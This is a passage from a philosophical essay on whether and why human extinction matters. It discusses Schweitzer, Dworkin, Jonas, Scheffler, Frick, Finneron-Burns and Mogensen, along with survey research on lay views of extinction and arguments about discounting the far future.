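The last step of Schweitzer's argument is the weakest. A chess player knows that her opponent wants to win as much as she does, but she feels no duty to help him. Schweitzer replies that a will that reflects on itself feels compelled to be consistent, but he does not present this as a proof, and he calls ethics "non-rational" because no knowledge of the world supports it. It is also doubtful that plants and bacteria have a will. Martin (1993), in *Rethinking Reverence for Life*, finds pantheism and anthropomorphism in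 the ethic and traces both to its underlying metaphysics. Someone might still be able to keep the ideal without the metaphysics.

Schweitzer's ethical person helps a living thing without first asking how valuable its life is or how much it can feel. After rain he lifts a stranded worm off the road. On summer nights he keeps the window shut and works in stuffy air so that insects will not singe their wings on his lamp. In the translation by John Naish, excerpted as *The Ethic of Reverence for Life*, he also "shatters no ice crystal that sparkles in the sun". The revised English edition of 1929 leaves out the crystal, which is not alive and so does not fit an ethic based on the will to live.

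Schweitzer refused to rank lives because, he argued, we call creatures higher or lower according to how close they seem to us, and we have no idea what importance they have in themselves (quoted in Barsam, *The Fellowship of Life*).

### Guilt that no total removes

Nobody can live like this consistently. Schweitzer describes himself as a hunter of the mouse in his house and a "mass-murderer of the bacteria" that might make him ill, and he eats plants and animals. He holds that harm is wrong even when we have to do it, and that whoever does it incurs guilt. He therefore rejects what he sees as the compromise of ordinary ethics, in which we work out how much harm we may do for how much benefit and call the result ethical.

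He applies this even to harm we do for other people's sake. An employer may have to dismiss a worker who drinks, to protect a business on which others depend. Schweitzer thinks anyone who sacrifices a life to preserve more lives is "unegoistically guilty". People who judge acts by expected value disagree, because they think an agent does nothing wrong when an act's expected benefits outweigh its harms, even if the agent feels sorry for the victims.

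Martin accuses Schweitzer of "guilt mongering", and one might ask what use guilt is if the act was unavoidable. Part of Schweitzer's answer is the practical point that people who believe a good result has cleared them stop looking for ways to avoid the harm. He says researchers who experiment on animals must not reassure themselves with the general thought that their work helps mankind. They must consider in each case whether the experiment is really necessary, and then keep the pain as small as they can. He adds that all of us owe animals more than we did before, because their suffering has helped us.

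Schweitzer also rejects avoiding responsibility in order to escape guilt, which would be like a housewife leaving her cook to kill the eels. An official in charge of a country's safety should therefore accept the post and the guilt that comes with it. When in doubt, Schweitzer thinks, the official should favor humanity, by which he means respect for the existence and happiness of individuals, over the objective.

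### Promoting and respecting

In "Consequentialism" (1991), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two responses to a value. We promote it if we act so that the world contains as much of it as possible. We honour or respect it if we let it govern our own conduct, even when acting against it would produce more of it elsewhere. If one lie would prevent five other people from lying, someone who wants to promote honesty has a reason to tell it, while someone who respects honesty will still refuse.

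Some values seem to call for respect as well as promotion. Scanlon observes that a person who betrayed a friend so that several strangers could make friends would not understand what is good about friendship. Humanists think that a planner who treats living people mainly as a means to a larger number of future ones similarly misunderstands the value of human life.

Schweitzer's own formula tells us to "promote" life, so he does not fit neatly on one side of this distinction. But he usually means helping living things to develop fully, and the worm and the insects already exist when he helps them. He does not suggest breeding more insects so that there will be more life to revere. He does sound like a maximiser when he defines civilisation as a condition in which there is "as much as possible" of a will to live that practises reverence towards other life. A strategist could quote that in favour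 of a long future with many reverent people in it. Yet Schweitzer also says that we would have reason to pursue civilisation even if we were certain that humanity would die out within a calculable time. He thinks civilisation is valuable in itself, however long it lasts.

### Dworkin on the sacred

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains more clearly why valuing life need not mean wanting more of it. *Life's Dominion* (1993), his book on abortion and euthanasia, divides things that are valuable in themselves into two kinds. Some are incrementally valuable: we want more of them however much we already have. His example is knowledge, at least for those who think it worth having for its own sake. Others are sacred, or inviolable, and are valuable only once they exist. Dworkin does not wish that Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but he would be appalled if someone deliberately destroyed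 an existing one.

Dworkin thinks most of us see animal species in the same way. We regret it when human activity wipes out a bird species, but few people think the world would be worse if it had always contained fewer species, or that we ought to engineer new ones. He thinks human life is sacred in this sense too. Each life embodies a creative investment, partly by nature (or God) and partly by parents and the person living it. Death wastes that investment, and Dworkin thinks the waste is usually greatest when a young person dies, with much already begun and little completed.

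A maximiser may find this arbitrary. If it is wonderful that one Tintoretto exists, why wouldn't another be wonderful too? Dworkin's answer is that we revere the painting because of how it came to be, and a painting that nobody has made has no such history. This doesn't prove that another masterpiece would add nothing to the world, but it explains how someone can consistently be horrified by the loss of a life and indifferent to how many lives there are. Bostrom's calculation treats life as incrementally valuable, and he needs an argument for that.

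### Cohen on keeping what we have

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, defended a form of conservatism that has little to do with party politics. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something of greater value. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value in it. We can also value it because of its special relation to us. For example, Cohen had used the same eraser since he became a lecturer some 46 years earlier, and he would have hated to lose it, even though he could easily have bought a better one. He adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

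Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead explains Cohen's bias by our attachment to things that form part of our lives. Severing an attachment is painful, so we have a reason to favour a thing that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. This explanation makes the bias easier to justify, because even a utilitarian counts pain, but less useful to a critic of the strategy. The bias would not protect a valuable thing that nobody knows about, and if humanity died out suddenly, nobody would be left to feel the loss.

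### The old wood

Suppose a landowner wants to fell a wood of 500 old oaks and promises to plant 5,000 on better soil a few miles away. In time the new wood will be more beautiful and support more wildlife. If our only aim is to promote the value of woodland, and we trust the landowner, we should agree to the plan.

Schweitzer would object that each oak is a life, that killing 500 of them is unnecessary, and that planting trees elsewhere does not undo the wrong. On Dworkin's account, we should not destroy the old wood because it is the product of centuries of growth, but the world loses nothing sacred if nobody plants the new one. Cohen could admit that the new wood would be better and still want to keep the old one.

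Dworkin and Cohen would resist the strategist's arithmetic to different degrees. For Dworkin, people who are never born are like oaks that nobody plants, so their absence is not a loss that we can multiply by 10¹⁶. Cohen defends only a bias towards what already exists, which a large enough gain can presumably outweigh. His bias alone would justify saving the thousand living people in the earlier choice only if an existing life counted for more than ten million merely possible ones, and few conservatives would give it that much weight.

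### Carlsmith on "green"

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI and shares many of the strategists' concerns, thinks that people who plan for the far future tend to lack this kind of respect. His essay *On green* borrows a scheme of five colours from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In his version, white stands roughly for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is harder to sum up, but he associates it with nature, tradition, humility and a willingness to let things be.

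Carlsmith argues that we lose part of green when we translate it into the terms of another colour. A person can respect a forest without believing that it has interests, though a moralist may think that respecting nature just means not harming creatures that have interests. A person can also be glad to leave the forest alone even when they could cut it down, though someone who cares about power may think that respect means putting up with whatever we are too weak to change.

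Carlsmith contrasts green with what he calls "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. He connects this outlook with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, and thinks it can lead people to seek extreme control over the universe, on the reasoning that if nothing outside us can be trusted to turn out well, we had better run everything ourselves. Not every planner who puts survival first wants that much control, but Bostrom leans in this direction when he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

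Carlsmith has doubts about green too. Cancer and parasites are natural, and people who admire the natural order can end up accepting deaths they could have prevented. Yudkowsky makes this complaint in his fantasy story *The Sword of Good*, whose hero discovers that the supposedly good side has been defending a cruel world. Carlsmith wants planners to have more of green's respect, but he does not think it should settle every question. That seems right, since vaccination also interferes with nature.

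### When lives conflict

Schweitzer admits that he has no rule for such conflicts. He thinks we can make only "subjective decisions", guided by the strongest sense of responsibility we can manage. Critics call him inconsistent, and Barsam mentions that Schweitzer had fish caught to feed his sick pelicans. If no life ranks above another, it is hard to see why one pelican should get several fish. Schweitzer could say that he incurred guilt by killing the fish, but that would not explain why he favored the pelicans. Martin lists "excessive subjectivity" among the ethic's faults, and the charge seems fair here.

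Reverence for life doesn't help much with the choice between the thousand patients and the small reduction in extinction risk, either. Both projects preserve life and neither requires us to kill anyone. Schweitzer tells us to help all the life we can, but he doesn't say whom to help when we cannot help everyone.

Schweitzer is more useful on when we may do harm. A farmer who has mown a thousand flowers to feed his cows must not idly knock the head off one more on the way home. He may cut the thousand because the cows have to eat, but destroying the extra one serves no need. Likewise, someone who wants to test a pandemic vaccine on monkeys must show that the test is necessary, not merely that its expected benefit is larger than the harm. The strategist can often show this, but has to do so case by case, and can't do it just by citing a very large number of future people.

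Dworkin offers somewhat more guidance, because he can say that some deaths waste more than others. But he thinks people who agree that life is sacred can still disagree about abortion, depending on the relative weight they give to nature's investment in a life and to human investment in it.

### Animals and the label "humanist"

An ethic that protects worms and flowers may seem ill-suited to defending specifically human worth. A critic could even argue that it favours human extinction, because humans kill far more animals than there are humans, and the total might count against us if every life counted equally. Schweitzer avoids this conclusion because he does not add lives up, and because anyone who killed people to save animals would be guilty of killing those people. Someone who combines his refusal to rank lives with Bostrom's arithmetic would find the conclusion much harder to avoid.

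Schweitzer also gives human beings a special position without calling their lives more valuable. He describes nature as a "ghastly drama" in which one creature survives by harming another and knows nothing of it. A thinking person becomes aware of the will to live in other creatures and wants to be at one with it. As far as Schweitzer can tell, this happens only in humans. If humanity disappeared, plenty of life might remain, but perhaps nobody would be left to revere it.

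So the label "humanist" fits him loosely. He values human beings because they can take responsibility for others, not because they are our own species. That view would give him no obvious reason to object if another thoughtful and compassionate creature took over that responsibility, provided that nobody killed us to make room for it.

### Whether reverence demands action against extinction

A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy billions of existing lives, so anyone who reveres life has a strong reason to prevent it. The harder case is a peaceful end in which people stop having children, because no one's life is cut short.

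Dworkin does hold that the survival and flourishing of humanity are themselves sacred. He uses this to explain our concern for future generations, which he thinks is not a matter of justice to particular people. We can want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible, just as we can want to save a species of bird without wanting as many birds as possible. Hans Jonas goes further and argues that we have a duty to keep humanity in existence. Schweitzer's principle gives weaker support for preserving humanity because it concerns individual living things.

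Schweitzer's own conduct shows that reverence for life is at least compatible with trying to prevent a catastrophe. In January 1957 Norman Cousins, an American editor who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, visited Lambaréné and urged him to speak out. Schweitzer had always avoided political statements, but he decided that stopping nuclear tests was a clear enough aim. Radio Oslo broadcast his "Declaration of Conscience" on 23 April. Wittner's *Blacklisting Schweitzer* quotes him as calling every further nuclear explosion "a catastrophe for the human race, a catastrophe that must be prevented". Stations in about 50 countries carried the declaration, and some 225,000 people in Norway signed it.

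Two days later Libby (1957), a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied in public. He argued that fallout exposed Americans to between 0.7 and 3 per cent as much external radiation as natural sources did. He said that the dose children's bones received from strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout, was about the same as the extra dose a person would get from cosmic rays by moving from a beach to a hill a few hundred feet high. Libby accepted that there was some risk, but he weighed it against "the terrible risk of abandoning the defense effort", because he thought the survival of the free world depended on that effort.

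Libby reasoned much as a survival-first planner would, although he feared for the survival of the free world rather than of humanity. He accepted a small harm to prevent what he thought would be a much greater one. Schweitzer (1958), in *Peace or Atomic War*, questioned Libby's right to do so. Officials kept referring to a "permissible" amount of radiation, and Schweitzer asked who had permitted it. The nuclear powers were imposing the risk on everyone else, including the Japanese, whose repeated appeals they had turned down. Schweitzer also disputed the science, arguing that Libby's side paid too little attention to radioactive material inside the body and to genetic damage that might appear generations later.

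In *One World or None*, Zagorac reads the campaign as applying reverence for life to a question of global importance, with each individual responsible for future generations as well as the present one. The future people Schweitzer worried about were children who would be born with serious defects because of the tests. He did not argue from the number of people who would never be born if humanity died out. We would expect this from someone who respects life and isn't trying to increase the amount of it.

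The example is limited as evidence because most of what Schweitzer said about fallout would also persuade a utilitarian who accepted his medical claims. The campaign also asked governments to stop doing something harmful, so preventing a catastrophe and refusing to do harm required the same action. The two can conflict, for instance if the only way to stop an engineered plague is to imprison innocent people. Schweitzer would say that whoever gives the order is guilty, but he might not say they should refuse to give it.

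Even with his reverence for life, Schweitzer still had to compare risks. In the last of his 1958 broadcasts, he said the world had to choose between continuing an arms race that would probably end in nuclear war and giving up nuclear weapons in the hope that the great powers would manage to live in peace. He thought the second risk was the better one to take. The United States suspended its nuclear tests that October, after the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own. Wittner thinks world opinion had much to do with the suspension, and that Schweitzer was justified in claiming some credit. The moratorium lasted 34 months, according to Maison Schweitzer's *Peace or atomic war*.

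## Reasons to preserve humanity that do not count unborn lives

Schweitzer campaigned against the bomb on behalf of the people it would kill or injure. Parfit thought a nuclear war could cause an even greater loss than these deaths and injuries. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If only deaths counted, the opposite would be true, because with eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more.

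Bostrom explains the second gap by counting unborn lives, but critics who reject his arithmetic have other explanations to consider. Parfit himself also suggested that people who care about science, art and moral progress should agree with him, because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. That reason doesn't depend on how many people there will be. Hans Jonas, Samuel Scheffler, Johann Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns have all tried to explain what would be bad or wrong about the end of humanity without counting unborn lives. They disagree a good deal about how much anyone should give up to prevent it.

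### Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity

Jonas, a German-born philosopher, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. He argues that earlier moral philosophers could take future people for granted because nothing anyone did could end the species. Now that technology has made this possible, we need to know whether humanity ought to go on, and Jonas thinks traditional ethics never answered that question.

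Jonas bases the duty to preserve humanity on what he calls the idea of Man, which requires that there be people in the world to embody it. His argument doesn't depend on a right of future people to be born, since someone who doesn't exist makes no demands and isn't wronged by never existing. As far as we know, only human beings can take responsibility for what they do. Every other duty presupposes that such beings exist, so Jonas concludes that our first duty is to make sure they continue to exist.

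Jonas's imperative, modelled on Kant's, is to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life". It follows that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity, though people may gamble with their own savings and, in some circumstances, their own lives. When forecasts conflict, Jonas wants us to give priority to the gloomier ones. He allows that a statesman may sometimes risk everything other people have to avert a supreme evil, but never to reach a supreme good.

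Jonas gives extinction risk a higher priority than the other three do, and he and Bostrom would agree about many dangers, such as engineered plagues. But Bostrom wants humanity to advance to technological maturity, partly because a mature civilisation could create enormous value. Jonas would count that value as a supreme good, which in his view does not justify risking extinction. He would be satisfied with a few million people living modestly, provided they could still answer for their actions, but not with ten billion contented people who had lost that ability.

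Jonas's ban on gambling is difficult to obey because refusing a technology can also be a gamble. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that a system able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Humanity therefore faces some risk whether or not it builds the system. If Jonas tells us to choose the smaller risk, his ban becomes something close to maxipok, and we still need to know the probabilities.

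The argument for the first duty is also incomplete. A judge's duty to decide cases fairly doesn't include a duty to make sure that there are cases. Likewise, people who can bear responsibility must bear it well, but it doesn't follow that they must produce successors who can. Jonas saw that he needed a further argument, so he argued that nature contains purposes and that a world with purposes is better in itself than a world without any, which are demanding metaphysical claims to ask a biosafety committee to accept.

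### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Scheffler starts from what people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He asks each reader to imagine living to a natural old age, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after the reader's death. He expects most of us to be horrified, even though the collision would not shorten our own lives.

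A catastrophe that ended humanity would shorten the lives of our children and friends, and that may be all that horrifies us about it. So Scheffler considers the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where humanity has become infertile. Everybody now alive will live out a normal life, but nobody will come after them. Scheffler conjectures that many people would still sink into apathy, as they do in the novel. There would be little point in starting cancer research that might take fifty years to produce a treatment. He suspects that even reading, music and good food might lose some of their appeal.

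Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on our confidence that others will live after us. Yet most of us value these things while knowing that we will die. He concludes that, in this respect, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

A 2020 New Statesman article on the same theme shows more clearly which activities need successors. Medical researchers and political activists work towards goals they may not live to see achieved. Philosophers, novelists, athletes and religious believers take part in practices that began before them and that get some of their meaning from continuing. Other activities, such as teaching a craft, are valuable partly because they pass something on.

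Living people's attachment to work and traditions that need future generations gives them their own reason to prevent extinction. This reason is as strong as the attachment and does not grow with the length of the future. A cancer researcher needs there to be a few more generations, but would hardly work differently on learning that humanity will last ten million years rather than one million. A planner who followed Scheffler would therefore take the risks of the next few centuries very seriously, but would not multiply their importance by 10¹⁶ future lives. A fairly small humanity could be enough, but a village of 500 survivors could not continue cancer research, even though it might keep its songs and prayers.

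Scheffler offers his claim about our reactions as a conjecture, and people might well react differently. In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Susan Wolf suggests that people facing the end might still find good reason to care for one another. Somebody whose life consists mainly of friends and a garden may not need posterity at all. Scheffler's reason would also weaken if people gradually stopped caring about what came after them, even though we might think that something had gone wrong with them.

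James Lenman raised a different difficulty in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002). Humanity will die out eventually, and some generation will have to live through the end. Postponing extinction spares us and our grandchildren but leaves the same despair to somebody else. Scheffler can accept this and still hold that we have a reason to protect our own successors, just as a parent who protects a child from an illness doesn't need to show that there will be less illness in the world. But he has not then shown that the history of the universe goes better if humanity lasts longer.

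### Frick on the value of humanity itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a reason to preserve humanity that would hold even for someone with no projects that depend on posterity. He develops the view that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the fitting response. He contrasts this with the view that we should keep humanity going because we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives.

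Frick rejects the idea that we have a reason to create people just because they would be happy. Elsewhere he compares this with promising. We ought to keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Likewise, we ought to make sure that any children we have will flourish, but their happiness alone would give us no reason to have them. Humanity as a whole is different because it already exists, with its unusual capacities for thought, feeling and moral concern. We can want to preserve it without wanting more of it, as Dworkin wants to preserve a Tintoretto. Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things is similar, though Frick applies the idea to a species whose members are constantly replaced.

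Frick's two explanations can favour different futures. Suppose we could have either a million people at any one time for a million years, or ten billion people for ten thousand years. The first future contains 10¹² years of human life and the second contains 10¹⁴, so someone who totals up happy life should prefer the second if the lives are equally good. Frick's view seems to favour the first, because humanity lasts a hundred times as long.

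Extinction risk therefore gets substantial priority, but Frick doesn't give it a value that would outweigh every other good. We can value something for its own sake without sacrificing everything else to protect it. A small population would be enough, as long as it kept whatever makes humanity valuable, which Frick doesn't specify. In a later essay, *‘Humanity’* (2024), Finneron-Burns notes that philosophers often build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it, then talk about it as if it were a kind of corporation, separate from the human beings who belong to it.

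In *Why prevent human extinction?*, James Fanciullo argues against all views that add a value of this kind to the welfare of future people. The two values eventually conflict, and he thinks such views have no plausible way to settle the conflict. For example, the million people in the long future might have lives only just worth living, while the ten billion in the short one would thrive. If humanity's survival takes priority, we seem to be keeping the species going by accepting worse lives for its members. If welfare takes priority whenever there is enough of it, every choice may again depend on Bostrom's very large numbers.

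Counting welfare alone also creates a problem. In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton observes that a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia simply by being bigger or lasting longer. Yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. Frick could say that a humanity living under permanent tyranny had lost much of what made it worth sustaining. But he would then need to say which capacities count and how much of them we could lose, so he could not leave the meaning of "humanity" open.

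### Finneron-Burns on what extinction does to living people

Finneron-Burns suspects that we do not need a value of humanity at all. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four things that might make extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born; rational life and civilisation would disappear; existing people might suffer pain or early death; and people might suffer psychologically, for example from knowing that nobody would follow them.

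As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two, since the unborn cannot object on their own behalf. The loss of civilisation is not in itself a loss to anyone in particular, although people who love it may grieve for it. If somebody caused the infertility in Scheffler's world, that would therefore be wrong because of the despair of the people living there.

Finneron-Burns gives extinction risk no special place. Both of Parfit's wars would wrong the people they killed, and the second would wrong its additional 80 million victims in the same way. Preventing extinction would matter for the same reasons as preventing any other disaster that killed or terrified people, and Curran's discount for small probabilities could apply to it too. On this account, a small population would be acceptable, and so would extinction, provided that we reached that point without wronging anyone. For example,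 extinction would be unobjectionable if every adult freely decided not to have children and nobody minded.

In practice, the last people would grow old with no younger nurses, farmers or electricians, and most of them would have a serious complaint about that. Even if machines looked after them well and they were content, many people would still think that something terrible was happening. Finneron-Burns has to explain that reaction as a mistake, or as regret about something that wrongs nobody.

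Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to both Frick and Finneron-Burns, who assume that never existing cannot harm a merely possible person and that such a person therefore has no claim on us to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek draw on Parfit's late suggestion that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it isn't better for them than never existing. If so, a contractualist might have to recognise a claim to be born, though perhaps a weaker one than an existing person's claim to be helped. The unborn would then count, but Bostrom's sum would not follow, since a contractualist could still refuse to add the claims together.

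### Whether a world without us would be worse

Anyone who denies that happy lives make the world better risks being led to antinatalism. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes this as the position that extinction would be morally better than long survival, even if the additional people would have been happy and harmed nobody. Few humanists want to accept that position. Population ethicists, who compare outcomes with different numbers of people, have studied how close humanists come to it.

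Mogensen (2023) reviews the main theories in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. A shorter version of this review appears as "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?" in the essay volume edited by Greaves and colleagues. He pays particular attention to the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Frick and many other critics of Bostrom hold some version of this view.

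Mogensen shows that the asymmetry does not imply that extinction would be better. It appears to because some of the billions of people still to be born will be wretched, and the future looks bad overall if their misery counts against it and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing. But suppose Afryea is the only person, with a lifetime welfare of 5, where anything above zero is a life worth living. Adding two people at 1 each is neutral, so it doesn't make things worse. If their welfare then changes to −1 and 5, one loses 2 and the other gains 4, which is plausibly an improvement. So the world with Afryea, one bad life and one good life need not be worse than the world with Afryea alone, which means that adding a good life can cancel something bad.

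Unfortunately for Frick, it can also cancel something good. Mogensen compares these outcomes:

| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Never exists |
| Second | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |

The third outcome differs from the first only by adding Beom-seok, whose life is worth living, so under the asymmetry it isn't better than the first. But it is better than the second, because the same two people exist in both, and in the third they share equally and have a total welfare of 10 instead of 7. If the second were better than the first, the third would have to be better than the first too. Since it isn't, the second isn't better than the first either, even though Afryea is better off in it and Beom-seok has a life worth living. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it stops gains and losses from counting when they otherwise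 would.

The same reasoning applies if the final value of humanity replaces Afryea's extra unit. If humanity survives, the world gains that value and also a vast number of lives worth living. Adding those lives might offset the gain, and Frick could not then say that survival was better overall. Mogensen claims only that this could happen, and nobody knows how much value the neutral lives can offset. He also compares only how good the outcomes are, setting aside duties that don't depend on that. Jonas could still insist that we must not gamble with humanity, whichever outcome is better, and Finneron-Burns never claimed that a longer history would be better.

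Mogensen also challenges Parfit's appeal to future achievements. Parfit assumed that we should judge human history by its highest peaks, but we might care more about the average, as we sometimes do with an artist's career. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*. By that standard, a long and comfortable decline could make human history worse. It seems odd, though, to wish that people would never exist because they would achieve less than their ancestors did.

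Mogensen also asks whether humanity deserves the protection we give the Grand Canyon. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. A conservative has a further reason for doubt, because we have been destroying other valuable things. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions. Qureshi and Wiblin report that in an interview recorded in December 2025, Mogensen took such arguments seriously but concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

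### What people say about extinction

Parfit gave his own judgement and also predicted what most people would judge. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the latter were counted as judging extinction uniquely bad.

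The researchers also varied the description. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, they described a future better than today's "in every conceivable way". The table shows the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

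| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students, and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Parfit's prediction held in the three samples that were not chosen for their views. The American study replicated most of the British results, although its sterilisation result fell just short of statistical significance.

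The percentages exclude anyone who gave a different ranking, including anyone who preferred extinction to a catastrophe that a fifth of humanity survived. In the basic version, this excludes 34 of the 99 Oxford students, and only 24 of the 99 judged extinction uniquely bad.

Schubert and colleagues think participants concentrated on the immediate victims and overlooked the long-term future. They suggest that more reflection might lead people to Parfit's view, and found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to share it. But the long-term reminder also directed participants' attention to a particular consideration, and a reminder about grieving families might have moved them the other way. The views of people who already work against existential risk are also weak evidence of what an undecided person would conclude, since many of them presumably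 took up the work because they held Parfit's view.

The utopia version doesn't show whether people were counting happy lives, because participants read both that humanity's survival would bring less suffering and more happiness and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Someone persuaded by Frick or Scheffler could choose the second difference because of that loss alone. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called extinction bad, yet the average answer to whether a new happy person makes the world better was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to neutral. So many people may oppose extinction without accepting the premise that Bostrom needs, though the survey doesn't show that they would be right to.

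In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) returned to some of these questions but did not repeat the three-outcome test. About two thirds of the American participants and 70 per cent of the Chinese participants said extinction within a century or so would be bad. The American participants gave the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying as the strongest reasons. Each of the four philosophers could cite some of these findings in support.

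When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". A later group of 251 ranked it against other aims and on average placed it sixth of eight, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median member of the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction came first.

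In another study, some participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions, and then had to apply it to extinction. They gave extinction no more priority than untrained participants did, possibly because they had not learned to apply the method to a new subject. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that people may simply care more about relieving suffering now than about safeguarding humanity's future, a possibility their studies did not examine closely.

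## Care for living people, personal commitments and the far future

The second premise of the survival-first strategy is that each future life counts as much as a life now. If most people care more about relieving suffering now than about safeguarding humanity's future, a defender of the strategy has to say they are mistaken. Contractualists mostly object to how Bostrom uses the premise to add up lives. Other critics reject the premise itself, in defense of the people and projects we already care about.

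In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter in the essay collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, Riedener (2025) imagines the United States choosing between helping Ukraine and slightly lowering the risk from AI. If a septillion (10²⁴) people may live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting them is worth as much in expectation as affecting a quadrillion (10¹⁵) for certain. On this reasoning, the 43 million Ukrainians hardly matter to the decision. Riedener accepts the longtermist's population figures, the tiny probabilities and the claim that we have strong reasons to bring people into existence. He denies only that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries.

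### Discounting for time

The simplest way to deny this is to give a benefit slightly less weight for each year we wait for it. Philosophers and economists call this a pure time preference. It is separate from the chance that future people will never exist or that our help will not reach them, which the expected-value calculation already includes.

Suppose that benefits in any year count 99.99 per cent as much as benefits a year earlier. This discount of 0.01 per cent a year takes off only about 1 per cent in a century. But over a million years it compounds:

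0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

Riedener points out that our interests would then be more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people living a million years from now.

Few philosophers accept a discount of this kind, because the mere passing of time doesn't seem to matter. Riedener imagines that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on, without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday is tomorrow, the freeze doesn't change how much reason you have to buy a present, but the 0.01 per cent discount would reduce it by about a tenth.

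The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 0.001 per cent a year, people in a million years would count for about one 22,000th as much as we do, and a septillion of them would again outweigh everyone alive. Anyone who uses discounting to reject the longtermist's conclusion needs an independent reason for choosing the higher rate.

### Why kinship and gratitude discount too little

Time may matter because relationships weaken over it. Mogensen has suggested that the present generation as a whole may be less closely related to more remote future generations, much as a woman is less closely related to her great-grandchildren than to her grandchildren. He does not use this idea against longtermism, and Riedener doubts that anyone could. Even our most remote descendants are at least as closely related to us as living strangers are, and we ought to care a good deal about living strangers.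 If we could help a quadrillion unrelated strangers alive today, that would matter more than almost anything else we could do.

Gratitude, compensation and friendship have the same limitation. They give us reasons to do more for people who have helped us, people we have harmed and people we are fond of. But we still owe something to everyone else, and even a modest concern for each person becomes overwhelming when multiplied by a quadrillion future people. Riedener therefore needs a reason to care less about a person in the far future than about a living stranger.

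He offers two reasons, which rest on two assumptions that he admits are controversial. The first assumption is an objective list theory of welfare, according to which a life goes well at least partly because it contains things like friendship, achievement and virtue, and not only because it is pleasant or satisfies the person's desires. The second is that life in the far future will be radically different from ours in ways we cannot foresee, and that we can influence it only very indirectly. Longtermists often encourage this second assumption. Toby Ord, for example, writes that our descendants might discover entirely new categories of value.

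### Leah and the goods we cannot imagine

Riedener's argument from authenticity begins with Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne. She leads meditations and organises retreats, but she finds sitting and breathing tedious, has never had the clarity of mind she praises, and doesn't really believe the philosophy. But she feels at home in her modern dance classes. Something seems wrong with her life, and Riedener thinks the problem is that she acts on a value she does not genuinely appreciate.

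Riedener says that we genuinely appreciate a value only if we care about it beyond acting on it, and care because of the features that make the thing valuable. People who have lost their sense of taste to COVID cannot appreciate a delicious soup in this way, so their compliments to the chef are inauthentic. He claims that inauthenticity gives us a reason against an action, or weakens our reasons for it, but not that it makes the action morally wrong.

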